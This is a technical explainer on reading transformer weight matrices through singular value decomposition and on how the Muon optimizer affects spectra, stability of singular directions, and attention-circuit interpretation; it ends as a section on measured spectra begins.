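# Interpreting the top singular directions of transformers trained with Muon

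## Background: reading a transformer from its weights, and what Muon changes

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Most interpretability methods run the network on text and record what happens inside. A smaller group examines only the weights, the matrices of numbers learned in training. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a weight matrix into pieces ordered by strength. They then inspect the strongest few, hoping that each corresponds to something the model has learned to do.

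That hope depends on the strongest pieces standing out from the rest. Researchers developed these methods on models trained with Adam, for years the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Since 2024, many developers have moved to Muon, an optimizer that makes every update equally strong in all directions. The resulting weight matrices tend to have their strength spread more evenly across directions. Do the top directions of such a model still carry information? And can researchers interpret rank curves computed from checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved during training) the same way they did under Adam?

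### The decomposition and its summary numbers

Every real matrix $W$ has a decomposition

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ is a rank-one matrix with an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, the singular value. The input directions are orthonormal, and so are the output directions. Multiplying a vector $x$ by $W$ takes the component of $x$ along each $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result along $u_i$. The spectrum of $W$ is the ordered list of its singular values.

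A small case shows the arithmetic:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The piece on the left has singular value 6.71 and turns inputs along (1, 1) into outputs along (1, 3). The other has singular value 2.24 and turns inputs along (1, −1) into outputs along (3, −1). The squared singular values are 45 and 5, which add up to 50, the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Papers often call this sum the energy, and the top direction holds 90% of it. If the two singular values were equal, the matrix's singular directions would not be unique, which is why the gap between neighbouring values matters so much for theory.

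Weight matrices in language models have hundreds or thousands of singular values, and researchers compress them into one number. The stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the top direction:

$$\text{stable rank}(W)=\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The effective rank treats the spectrum as a probability distribution $p$ and takes the exponential of its entropy:

$$\text{effective rank}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

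Some papers define $p$ by normalizing the singular values, $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, and others by normalizing their squares, $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$. All these measures give 1 for a rank-one matrix and $k$ for a matrix with $k$ equal non-zero singular values, and scaling the matrix by a non-zero constant doesn't change them. They generally differ when the non-zero singular values are unequal. For example, the small matrix above has a stable rank of 1.11 and an effective rank of 1.38 from the squares or 1.75 from the singular values.

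On larger matrices the disagreement can mislead. Suppose one singular value is 10 and the other 99 are all 1. The stable rank is 2.0, the effective rank computed from the squared singular values is about 20, and the effective rank computed from the singular values themselves is about 88. Someone who saw only the 88, out of a possible 100, would think the spectrum was nearly flat, although its top direction is ten times as strong as any other. An effective rank therefore means little unless the normalization is given, and even then it is not enough to tell whether a dominant direction exists.

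### Residual stream, heads and circuits

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the transformer in a form that shows which matrices to decompose. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back. Layers communicate only through this vector, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

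Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and although efficient code stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, Elhage and colleagues observed that this equals running each head separately and summing what they write. A head has four matrices: query, key, value and output. Leaving out biases and layer normalization, the head adds to the token at position $i$ the vector

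$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. The attention weights come from a softmax over the scores $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j$, which implementations usually divide by the square root of the head dimension.

The four matrices thus enter only as two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which tokens attend to which. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes to the residual stream when it attends to a given token. Both are square matrices as wide as the residual stream, but their rank is at most the dimension of the head, which is much smaller, often 64 or 128 according to Elhage and colleagues. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 128-dimensional heads, at most 128 of a circuit's 4,096 singular values are nonzero, so a flat spectrum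 for a head means one that is flat over those 128.

In the OV circuit, the singular vector $v_i$ is a direction the head reads from the attended token, and $u_i$ is the direction it writes. In the QK circuit, one singular vector of each pair describes the attending token and the other describes the attended token. Multiplying the circuits by the embedding matrix and the unembedding matrix (the output head, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token) converts them into tables indexed by vocabulary, so a direction can be read as a list of words.

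The MLP, the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer, applies a non-linear function between its input and output matrices. No single matrix product summarizes it, so researchers decompose the two matrices separately. For both heads and MLPs, *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) folds the bias terms into slightly enlarged matrices, decomposes those, and treats every rank-one term as a candidate for a separate function inside the component. Much weight-based work shares this premise. It is an assumption about the trained model, because the algebra guarantees only that the terms add up to the matrix, not that each term has a single function.

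Elhage and colleagues worked on attention-only models of at most two layers, and their analysis fits newer architectures less well. In the model that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, keys and values are learned weighted sums over several tokens, queries pass through two matrices in a row, and queries and keys are both normalized before the dot product. One can still decompose each matrix, but the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ no longer gives the attention score.

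### What Muon does to an update

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced the optimizer for the matrices in a network's hidden layers. The name abbreviates "momentum orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz", which is also a fair description of the procedure. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, write it as follows. For each weight matrix, Muon first accumulates the gradient $G_t$ in a momentum matrix,

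$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+G_t .$$

It then takes the decomposition $M_t=USV^\top$, throws away the singular values, and keeps

$$O_t=UV^\top=(M_tM_t^\top)^{-1/2}M_t .$$

This is the polar factor of $M_t$, the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix, meaning one whose rows or columns (whichever are fewer) are unit vectors at right angles. If the small matrix from before were the momentum, its singular values 6.71 and 2.24 would both become 1, and the update would be

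$$\begin{pmatrix}0.89&-0.45\\0.45&0.89\end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions survive, and the information about which of them mattered more is gone.

Computing an SVD for every matrix at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the polar factor with matrix products alone. It divides $M_t$ by the square root of its energy, which brings all singular values to 1 or below, and then repeats

$$X \leftarrow aX+b\,(XX^\top)X+c\,(XX^\top)^2X .$$

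Substituting $X=USV^\top$ shows why this works. The matrices $U$ and $V$ stay the same, while each singular value $s$ becomes $as+bs^3+cs^5$. With the usual coefficients $(3.4445,\,-4.7750,\,2.0315)$, small values grow by a factor of about 3.4 per round, and large ones keep moving between roughly 0.7 and 1.2 without settling. After the usual five rounds, a singular value that starts at 0.001 reaches only about 0.47, so the weakest directions of a standard Muon update are still smaller than the others. *DeepSeek-V4* specifies ten rounds: eight with these coefficients, then two with $(2,\,-1.5,\,0.5)$, which bring the values close to 1. *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* (Kim and Oh) proves that the approximate version converges at the same rate as the exact one up to a constant factor, which approaches 1 very quickly as the number of rounds grows. The theorem does not describe the spectrum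 of the resulting weights.

The last step changes the weights. In the DeepSeek version,

$$W_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,W_{t-1}-\eta\,\gamma\sqrt{\max(n,m)}\;O_t ,$$

with learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and a constant $\gamma$. The square root compensates for the shape of the matrix: the typical entry of an $n\times m$ semi-orthogonal matrix has size $1/\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$, so after rescaling it has size $\gamma$, whatever the shape. Implementations differ here. The documentation of PyTorch, the widely used deep-learning library, offers both the original scaling and one from Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, whose purpose is to let users keep a learning rate and weight decay that they tuned for AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step). Any such factor multiplies the whole matrix by one number. It makes the update larger or smaller and leaves its spectrum as flat as before.

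Adam also equalizes, but entry by entry. It keeps a running average of each entry's gradient and another of its square, and divides the former by the square root of the latter, so that every weight moves by a similar amount. In the simplest approximation, which Qu and colleagues use in their own analysis, only the sign of each entry remains. Applied to the small matrix, that gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

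with singular values 1.62 and 0.62. The ratio between them is 2.6, down from 3.0 in the momentum and against 1 under Muon. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Allocation*, place the optimizers on one scale in this respect: plain gradient descent with momentum steps along each singular direction in proportion to its strength, Adam dampens the imbalance without removing it, and Muon steps equally along all.

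Adam's result also depends on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Muon's polar factor rotates with the stream, but a matrix of entrywise signs generally does not.

According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original implementation of Muon leaves the token embedding and the output head to Adam, and later developers mostly do the same. So even in a model described as trained with Muon, the matrices that translate a singular direction into a list of words were usually trained with Adam.

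### Which released models use it

Muon moved from small speed contests to very large models within about a year. Qu and colleagues list Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the models trained with it. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V4's developers report that they use Muon for most modules, for faster convergence and more stable training.

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026), the short version of a bachelor's thesis, has the fullest comparison of recent training recipes. The comparison covers mixture-of-experts models, in which a small matrix called the router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. Hernanz carefully compiled the entries from published reports and marked where the reports leave gaps.

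| Model | Use of Muon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Most modules; AdamW for embedding, output head, normalization weights and some small parameters | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K2 | MuonClip, a variant of Muon | Qu and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | No weight matrix listed as an exception | Hernanz |
| GLM-4.5 | All parameters except embeddings, biases and normalization gains | Hernanz |
| GLM-5.3 | Same setting as GLM-4.5, by inference from a chain of earlier reports | Hernanz |
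| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Muon, with the router on AdamW | Hernanz |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Most weight matrices moved from AdamW to a Muon variant in mid-training; router on AdamW | Hernanz |
| Moonlight, Trinity Large, Motif 3 | Muon | Hernanz |

Not every lab has switched to Muon; Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW. A model described as "trained with Muon" may also have been trained partly with AdamW. MiMo-V2.6's weights, for example, carry the effects of both optimizers, which nobody can separate from the final checkpoint alone. Comparing two released models makes the optimizer's effect even harder to identify, because the models also differ in data, size and architecture. Isolating that effect requires runs that differ only in the optimizer.

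### A flat update is not a flat weight matrix

Muon flattens each step, and the weights are the sum of many steps. Two perfectly flat updates can add up to a matrix with a single direction, here with singular values 2 and 0:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Over a long run, a direction that the updates push the same way every time grows in proportion to the number of steps, while one whose sign flips at random grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 steps of equal size, the first has grown by 10,000 step sizes and the second by roughly 100. Initialization and weight decay alter these numbers, but Muon does not force the accumulated spectrum to be flat.

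Muon does limit how fast any one singular direction can grow. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an update whose entries have a typical size of 1, every singular value of the update is 64 under Muon. Under the sign approximation of Adam, if the signs form a rank-one pattern, one singular value is 4,096 and the rest are zero. Real Adam updates lie somewhere between these cases, but the comparison explains why a top direction can outgrow the others much faster under Adam than under Muon.

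Qu and colleagues proved that flattening the updates can still produce weights of rank one. They considered a linear regression with one input vector $x$ and one target $y$, with the weights starting at zero and the step sizes shrinking slowly enough. In this setting, Muon with exact orthogonalization and no momentum converges to $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$, which has the smallest possible top singular value of any matrix that solves the problem. This matrix has rank one because the gradient always has rank one, and orthogonalization sets its single non-zero singular value to 1 and leaves the zeros unchanged. The sign version of Adam also converges to a rank-one matrix in this problem, so the weights have stable rank 1 under both optimizers, and the theorem cannot explain a difference between them. In the 561-million-parameter language models that Qu and colleagues trained, where gradients have many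 directions, Muon's weights did have the higher stable rank.

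## Theory: when a top singular direction is well defined

How much a flatter spectrum matters for interpretability depends first on how stable the singular directions are. A few more training steps, a different order of the training data or rounding to fewer bits would each have produced a slightly different weight matrix. A singular direction is worth interpreting only if it changes little under such perturbations, which depends largely on the spectral gap.

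### Equal singular values leave the directions arbitrary

Suppose two singular values of a matrix both equal $\sigma$. Their terms add up to $\sigma(u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top)$. Now rotate the two input directions within their plane by any angle, and rotate the two output directions by the same angle. The sum doesn't change:

$$u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top=u_1'v_1'^\top+u_2'v_2'^\top .$$

Both versions are valid decompositions of the same matrix. For the identity matrix, every orthonormal basis is a set of singular directions. Software still returns one answer, but which one depends on rounding error and the details of the algorithm. The matrix does determine the plane of inputs, the plane of outputs and the map from one to the other.

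Exact ties hardly ever occur in trained weights, but near ties cause almost the same trouble. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+d&e\\e&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with small positive $d$ and $e$. If $e$ were zero, the singular values would be $1+d$ and 1, with gap $d$, and the top direction would lie along the first axis. The entry $e$ turns it by an angle $\theta$ that satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2e/d$. With $e=0.05$ the results are as follows.

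| Gap $d$ | $2e/d$ | Turn of the top direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.9° |
| 0.05 | 2 | 31.7° |
| 0.01 | 10 | 42.1° |

As the gap shrinks to zero, the angle approaches 45°, however small $e$ is. A negative $e$ turns the direction the other way, so when the gap is tiny, changing the sign of a tiny entry rotates the top direction by almost 90°. Flipping the sign of $e=0.05$ moves no output by more than 10% of the input's length, but someone interpreting the top direction would get a completely different vector.

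### Wedin's theorem

Davis and Kahan proved the general result for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, and Wedin extended it to singular directions in 1972. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) has a convenient version. Let $E$ be the change to the matrix and $\|E\|$ its largest singular value. If $\|E\|$ is smaller than the gap $\sigma_r-\sigma_{r+1}$, then the space spanned by the top $r$ directions turns by an angle $\theta$ with

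$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\|E\|}{\sigma_r-\sigma_{r+1}-\|E\|}.$$

The bound holds for both input and output directions. The rotation is at most about the size of the perturbation divided by the gap. In the example with $d=1$, the theorem bounds the sine at 0.074, and the true value is 0.050. With $d=0.05$ or $d=0.01$, the perturbation is at least as large as the gap, so the theorem doesn't apply.

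For the top direction, $r=1$. A direction further down the list needs a gap to the singular values on both sides of it. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) derives bounds for individual singular vectors. It also bounds the input and output sides separately, whereas Wedin's theorem treats them together.

Muon makes the numerator easy to estimate. Every singular value of an exact Muon update equals the step size $s$, so $k$ further steps change the weights by at most $ks$ in any direction, apart from weight decay, which shrinks the matrix without rotating its singular directions. A top direction whose gap is many times $ks$ must therefore be nearly the same at both checkpoints. Adam has no comparable figure, because the largest singular value of its update varies from step to step.

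The theorem also covers groups of directions. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.01&0.05&0\\0.05&2&0.05\\0&0.05&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the off-diagonal entries, the singular values would be 2.01, 2 and 1, and the first two directions would be the first two axes. With them, the top direction turns by about 43°, but the plane spanned by the first two directions tilts by only 2.9°. If a wide gap separates a cluster of singular values from the rest, the directions in the cluster mix with each other but hardly at all with those outside it. The plane can then be interpretable even though the individual vectors in it mean little.

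A single spike above a flat bulk is the opposite, favourable case. In the earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and 99 equal to 1, the gap below the top singular value is 9. A perturbation of size 1, as large as any singular value in the bulk, can therefore turn the top direction by at most about 10°, though it can completely change the other 99.

A spectrum can also have small gaps throughout without being flat. For example, if a 128 × 128 matrix has singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 2, neighbouring values differ by about 0.008. A perturbation of size 0.01, half a percent of the top singular value, is larger than every gap, so Wedin's theorem guarantees nothing about any single singular direction or any group of them.

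This is a worst case, and random errors turn the direction much less. If the perturbation in that example has independent random entries, its component along any one pair of singular directions is only about 0.0004, and a first-order calculation gives a typical turn of around 4°. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) explains that Wedin's bound becomes loose or even vacuous under random noise, since it requires a gap comparable to the noise level, and proves a sharper version. According to *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025), some of the large improvements in this literature assume that the underlying matrix has low rank, which isn't true of a weight matrix with a flat spectrum. Training updates also aren't random noise, because the gradient depends on the weights it changes. A small gap is therefore a reason to check a direction's stability,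 for example by comparing checkpoints or seeds, but it doesn't prove that the direction is meaningless.

### A head with orthonormal weights has no preferred direction

These results bear directly on attention heads. Let $h$ be the dimension of the head, and suppose the $h$ rows of its query matrix are orthonormal, so that $W_QW_Q^\top=I$, and likewise for its key matrix. The singular values of the QK circuit are the square roots of the eigenvalues of

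$$(W_Q^\top W_K)^\top(W_Q^\top W_K)=W_K^\top (W_QW_Q^\top) W_K=W_K^\top W_K .$$

The right-hand side is the projection onto the row space of $W_K$. It has $h$ eigenvalues equal to 1, and the rest are 0. The circuit's nonzero singular values are therefore all equal, and any orthonormal basis of this space is a valid set of singular directions. The same is true of the OV circuit when the columns of $W_O$ and the rows of $W_V$ are orthonormal, because $(W_OW_V)^\top(W_OW_V)=W_V^\top W_V$ is also a projection.

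To see what this removes, consider how Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the decomposition. They write the score between an attending token $x_d$ and an attended token $x_s$ as

$$\sum_k (x_d\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_s),$$

and treat each $k$ as a possible channel through which earlier layers steer the head. When all the $\sigma_k$ are equal, one can rotate the $u_k$ and $v_k$ together, and every individual term changes while the sum stays the same. "The third channel of this head" then refers to nothing in the model.

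Most current models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates of each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the resulting score, $x^\top W_Q^\top R\,W_K\,y$, where the rotation $R$ depends only on the distance between the tokens. Since $R$ is orthogonal, the calculation above still applies, and a head with orthonormal weights has a flat circuit at every distance. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the token vectors beforehand and prove that, under mild assumptions about rank, one QK matrix per head then gives the correct scores at every distance.

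In real heads, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are at best approximately orthonormal. If the largest singular value of $W_Q$ is $a$ times its smallest, and that of $W_K$ is $b$ times its smallest, then the largest nonzero singular value of the QK circuit is at most $ab$ times the smallest. With $a=b=1.5$, the 128 nonzero singular values of a typical head all lie within a factor of 2.25 of each other. The next section covers the evidence on how flat the spectra of real models are.

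### The angles between two heads still carry information

A head with a flat spectrum still reads from one particular subspace of the residual stream and writes to another. Each subspace has only 128 of perhaps 4,096 dimensions, and training determines which subspaces the head uses. Multiplying matrices from different heads gives information about these subspaces.

Let head A write through $W_O^A$, with orthonormal columns, and let head B in a later layer read through $W_Q^B$, with orthonormal rows. The $h\times h$ matrix $W_Q^BW_O^A$ describes how A's output enters B's queries. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspace A writes to and the subspace B reads from. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only vectors orthogonal to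 those that gave the earlier angles. A cosine of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction, and a cosine of 0 means that some direction in one subspace is orthogonal to all of the other.

For example, suppose A writes into the plane of the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and B reads from the plane spanned by the first axis and a vector perpendicular to it, 60° from the second axis. Both heads have flat spectra, but their product has singular values 1 and 0.5. Its top singular direction is the first axis, the only direction that passes from A to B without shrinking, and the gap of 0.5 makes it stable. The nonzero singular values stay the same when the product is extended to the full circuits, from A's input through its OV circuit into B's QK circuit, because the outer factors are also orthonormal. The same holds for A's effect on B's keys and values.

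Some overlap occurs by chance. For two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles add up to 4 on average, out of a maximum of 128, and the largest cosine is about 0.35. Only overlap well beyond these values suggests that training created a connection.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how strongly two heads connect by summing the squared cosines of the angles between their weight subspaces. The paper compares this measure with the Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues, which divides the norm of the product of two circuits by the norms of the circuits and so gives more weight to directions with large singular values. For heads with orthonormal weights, the Composition Score is the square root of the sum of squared cosines,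 divided by $h$, so the two measures rank every pair identically. In a two-layer attention-only model, the sum of squared cosines was large only for the two pairs that link a head attending to the previous token with the strongest induction head, a head that continues repeated sequences. Subspace angles can therefore identify a known mechanism without singular values, at least in a small model.

### Which matrices the function determines

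The spectrum of a circuit can differ enormously from the spectra of its factors, a distinction the argument has so far ignored. For any invertible $h\times h$ matrix $P$, replacing $W_Q$ by $PW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $P^{-\top}W_K$ leaves the circuit unchanged because $P$ cancels in the product. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that the attention weights stay exactly the same. A similar change to $W_V$ and $W_O$ leaves their product unchanged.

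If a head of dimension 2 has orthonormal queries and keys and $P$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the query matrix ends up with singular values 10 and 1 and the key matrix with 1 and 0.1. The stable rank of each falls from 2 to 1.01. The query matrix now has a dominant direction, but the QK circuit still has two equal singular values and the head behaves as it did before. Conversely, a head whose QK circuit has a strong top direction can have a query matrix with equal singular values, if only the key matrix's singular values differ.

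Rescaling each head by a single number is enough to distort the spectrum of the stored query matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, where each head's query weights are multiplied by a factor $c$ and its key weights are divided by $c$. This doesn't change the shape of each head's own spectrum, but libraries store the query weights of all heads in one matrix. Suppose 32 heads of dimension 128 form a 4,096 × 4,096 orthogonal query matrix, with stable rank 4,096. Multiplying one head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 lowers the stable rank to 168, although the model computes the same function. The paper also notes that the gradients of the query and key weights scale in opposite directions, so ranking heads by gradient norm is no more reliable.

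The QK and OV products don't have this problem. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a converse for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. If two sets of weights compute the same function and satisfy conditions on rank and distinctness, their products must be equal, and their factors can differ only by invertible matrices of the kind above. One should therefore decompose the products rather than the factors.

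This freedom depends on the architecture. Under RoPE, a general $P$ no longer cancels, because it would have to commute with the position-dependent rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes the smaller set of transformations that remains and shows that it captures every symmetry of RoPE attention, while the freedom between values and outputs stays complete. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* shows that when all rotation frequencies differ, each pair of query and key coordinates can still be rotated and rescaled separately. A head of dimension 128 therefore has 64 independent scales, which is enough to distort a spectrum. If the model also normalizes queries and keys, *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that generically only sign flips of each pair survive. The normalization also cancels any overall scale. In such a model the spectra of the separate query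 and key matrices are more meaningful, but, as in DeepSeek-V4, the QK product alone no longer gives the score.

Weight decay pulls the query and key matrices towards a balanced factorization of the QK circuit, in which each matrix's singular values are the square roots of the circuit's. Such a factorization has the smallest sum of squared weights of any that gives the same circuit, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

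### Muon on all heads at once, or head by head

Muon doesn't act on circuits at all. If a step adds $\Delta_Q$ to the query matrix and $\Delta_K$ to the key matrix, the QK circuit changes by

$$\Delta_Q^\top W_K+W_Q^\top\Delta_K+\Delta_Q^\top\Delta_K,$$

which depends on the current weights and needn't be flat even when both updates are. Nor do all implementations feed Muon a single head's matrix. Many apply it to the queries of all heads together, and the consequences depend on the shape of that stacked matrix.

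If the stack has no more rows than columns and the momentum has full row rank, all rows of an exact update are orthonormal. Each head's slice of the update therefore also has orthonormal rows, so it is flat, just as if Muon had treated the head separately. But stacking also makes different heads' updates in any one step lie in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream.

When the stack has more rows than columns, only its columns are orthonormal, and the slices can be far from flat. Here is the momentum of two heads of dimension 2, stacked, and its polar factor:

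$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\\1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0\\0&0.32\\0.32&0\\0&0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values of the whole update are 1, but each head's slice keeps the threefold imbalance it had in the momentum, because Muon equalizes the singular values of the stacked matrix rather than those of each head.

This case is common in practice. In GPT-2 small, a matrix that holds queries, keys and values together has 2,304 rows and 768 columns. Earlier implementations of Muon orthogonalized such combined matrices whole, according to *Dion3* (2026), which describes a full set of methods for orthogonal updates and orthogonalizes the three parts separately. The training library Megatron-Core also separates them by default, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). In GPT-2 small, each of the three parts is square, so when they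 are orthogonalized separately, each slice of an exact update is flat.

Some developers go further and split by head. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that doing this for Qwen3.8-Next's queries, keys and values improves both loss and downstream benchmarks. *Dion3* reports instead that splitting all four attention matrices by head raised the loss throughout training, and its developers dropped the idea. They also note that GLM-5 benefited from a per-head split. GLM-5 uses multi-latent attention, which compresses the residual stream and then expands it into queries, keys and values for all heads. Such expansion matrices usually have many more rows than columns, which may be why splitting matters more there.

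Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization*, analyse a single step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the full matrix, $G_i$ its slice for the $i$-th group of heads, $r$ and $r_i$ their ranks, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ the sum of singular values. Separate treatment of the groups guarantees a larger decrease in loss when

$$\sum_i\|G_i\|_*-\|G\|_*\;>\;\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Big(\sum_i r_i-r\Big),$$

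where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the loss. The left side is the extra progress from flattening each group by itself, and the right side is the price of a larger total update. If every slice has full row rank and the stack does too, the price is zero and splitting can only help by this criterion.

Zhang and colleagues find that gradients are close to this condition in the main phase of training, but their experimental results are more mixed. They trained GPT-2 small on web text and got a final validation loss of 3.2780 with Muon on the full matrices and 3.2799 with Muon on each head. The per-head version was ahead early in training and then fell behind. The best result, 3.2722, came from splitting the twelve heads at random into two groups of six for queries and keys. These differences are small, and they are in loss, not in the weights' spectra.

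The case where several heads receive the same gradient is more interesting for interpretability. If $k$ heads share one rank-one gradient, an exact update of the full matrix gives each head a step of size $1/\sqrt{k}$ along it, whereas per-head Muon gives each a step of size 1. Per-head Muon should therefore let several heads learn the same direction without slowing each other down. Whether this leads to more duplicated heads in trained models is an open question, and a checkpoint described only as "trained with Muon" could come from either variant.

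### The limit case: weights constrained to be orthogonal

*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) stresses that Muon constrains only the update, not the weights. The natural way to constrain the weights too is to keep them on the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices with orthonormal columns (or rows, for a wide matrix), where every singular value is 1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Modular Manifolds* presents a version of Muon that does this, called manifold Muon. Each step looks for the best update among those that, to first order, keep the weights orthonormal, then replaces the weights by their polar factor to remove the small remaining error. In a three-epoch test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the first weight matrix of a small network ended with all singular values close to 1, and the network was more accurate than one trained with AdamW. Finding the best update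 originally took an inner loop of iterations, but *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba, 2026) derives an exact formula.

*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (Yoshihara, 2026) compares GPT-2 small models trained with several combinations of constraints. The unconstrained model reached a validation loss of 3.3855, and the one with Stiefel constraints on both attention and MLP matrices reached 3.3679. The best run, at 3.3544, kept the Stiefel constraint on attention but let the columns of the MLP matrices vary in length. Applying this looser constraint to attention made training unstable, as the largest singular values grew explosively. All runs used the same seed and hyperparameters, and Yoshihara warns against reading much into the small differences in loss.

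Such a model need not have exactly degenerate attention circuits. Yoshihara lists the constraint for the layer that holds the queries, keys and values of all heads in one matrix in nanoGPT, the code on which the experiment builds. That matrix is tall, so the example of the stacked heads applies to the weights themselves. All singular values of the full matrix are equal, while the query matrix of a single head can have any singular values between 0 and 1. Yoshihara attributes the stability of the constrained runs to bounded query and key matrices, which keep attention scores from exploding. That explanation is compatible with this, because no slice can have a larger singular value than the whole matrix.

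Experiments at larger scale suggest that developers have little reason to make weight matrices fully orthogonal. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters with fourteen variants of orthogonality. Making all rows of a matrix orthogonal clearly raised the loss, even when each row could have its own length. They then required orthogonality only within blocks of rows. In the smallest model, blocks of 8 changed the loss by about 0.001 and blocks of 32 raised it by 0.004 to 0.005, compared with a control that normalizes each row and gives it a learned length. The control beat well-tuned Muon at every model size. They also re-examined five earlier methods with reported gains from orthogonality and traced the gains to other causes, such as control of row lengths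 or the numerical precision of the baseline.

Letting each row have its own length removes the degeneracy. If a matrix has orthogonal rows of different lengths, its singular values are those lengths and its input directions are the normalized rows, so the decomposition returns the individual neurons or head coordinates. *ManifoldFlow* (Yi and Song, 2026) relaxes the constraint differently, by keeping an orthonormal basis and learning a bounded set of singular values for it.

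Hu and colleagues also measured how close ordinary training comes to orthogonal rows. Within windows of 32 adjacent rows, the average absolute cosine between two rows was 0.032 under tuned Muon, against 0.025 for random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Small average cosines don't determine the shape of the spectrum. If 1,024 unit rows all had a cosine of exactly 0.03 with each other, the matrix would have one singular value of 5.6 and all the others would be 0.98. A matrix can therefore have a clear top direction even when the angles between its rows look almost random, so checking for one requires computing the singular values.

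## Weight spectra measured under Muon and under Adam

Several groups have computed the singular values of models trained with Muon and with Adam, and their measurements suggest that trained weights often have a few strong directions above a broad bulk of weaker ones. A spectrum like this can fit two descriptions of Muon's weights that seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues conclude that Muon's weights are more isotropic than Adam's, meaning that the energy spreads more evenly over directions. In *NuMuon*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) report "pronounced low-rank structure" in Muon's weights.

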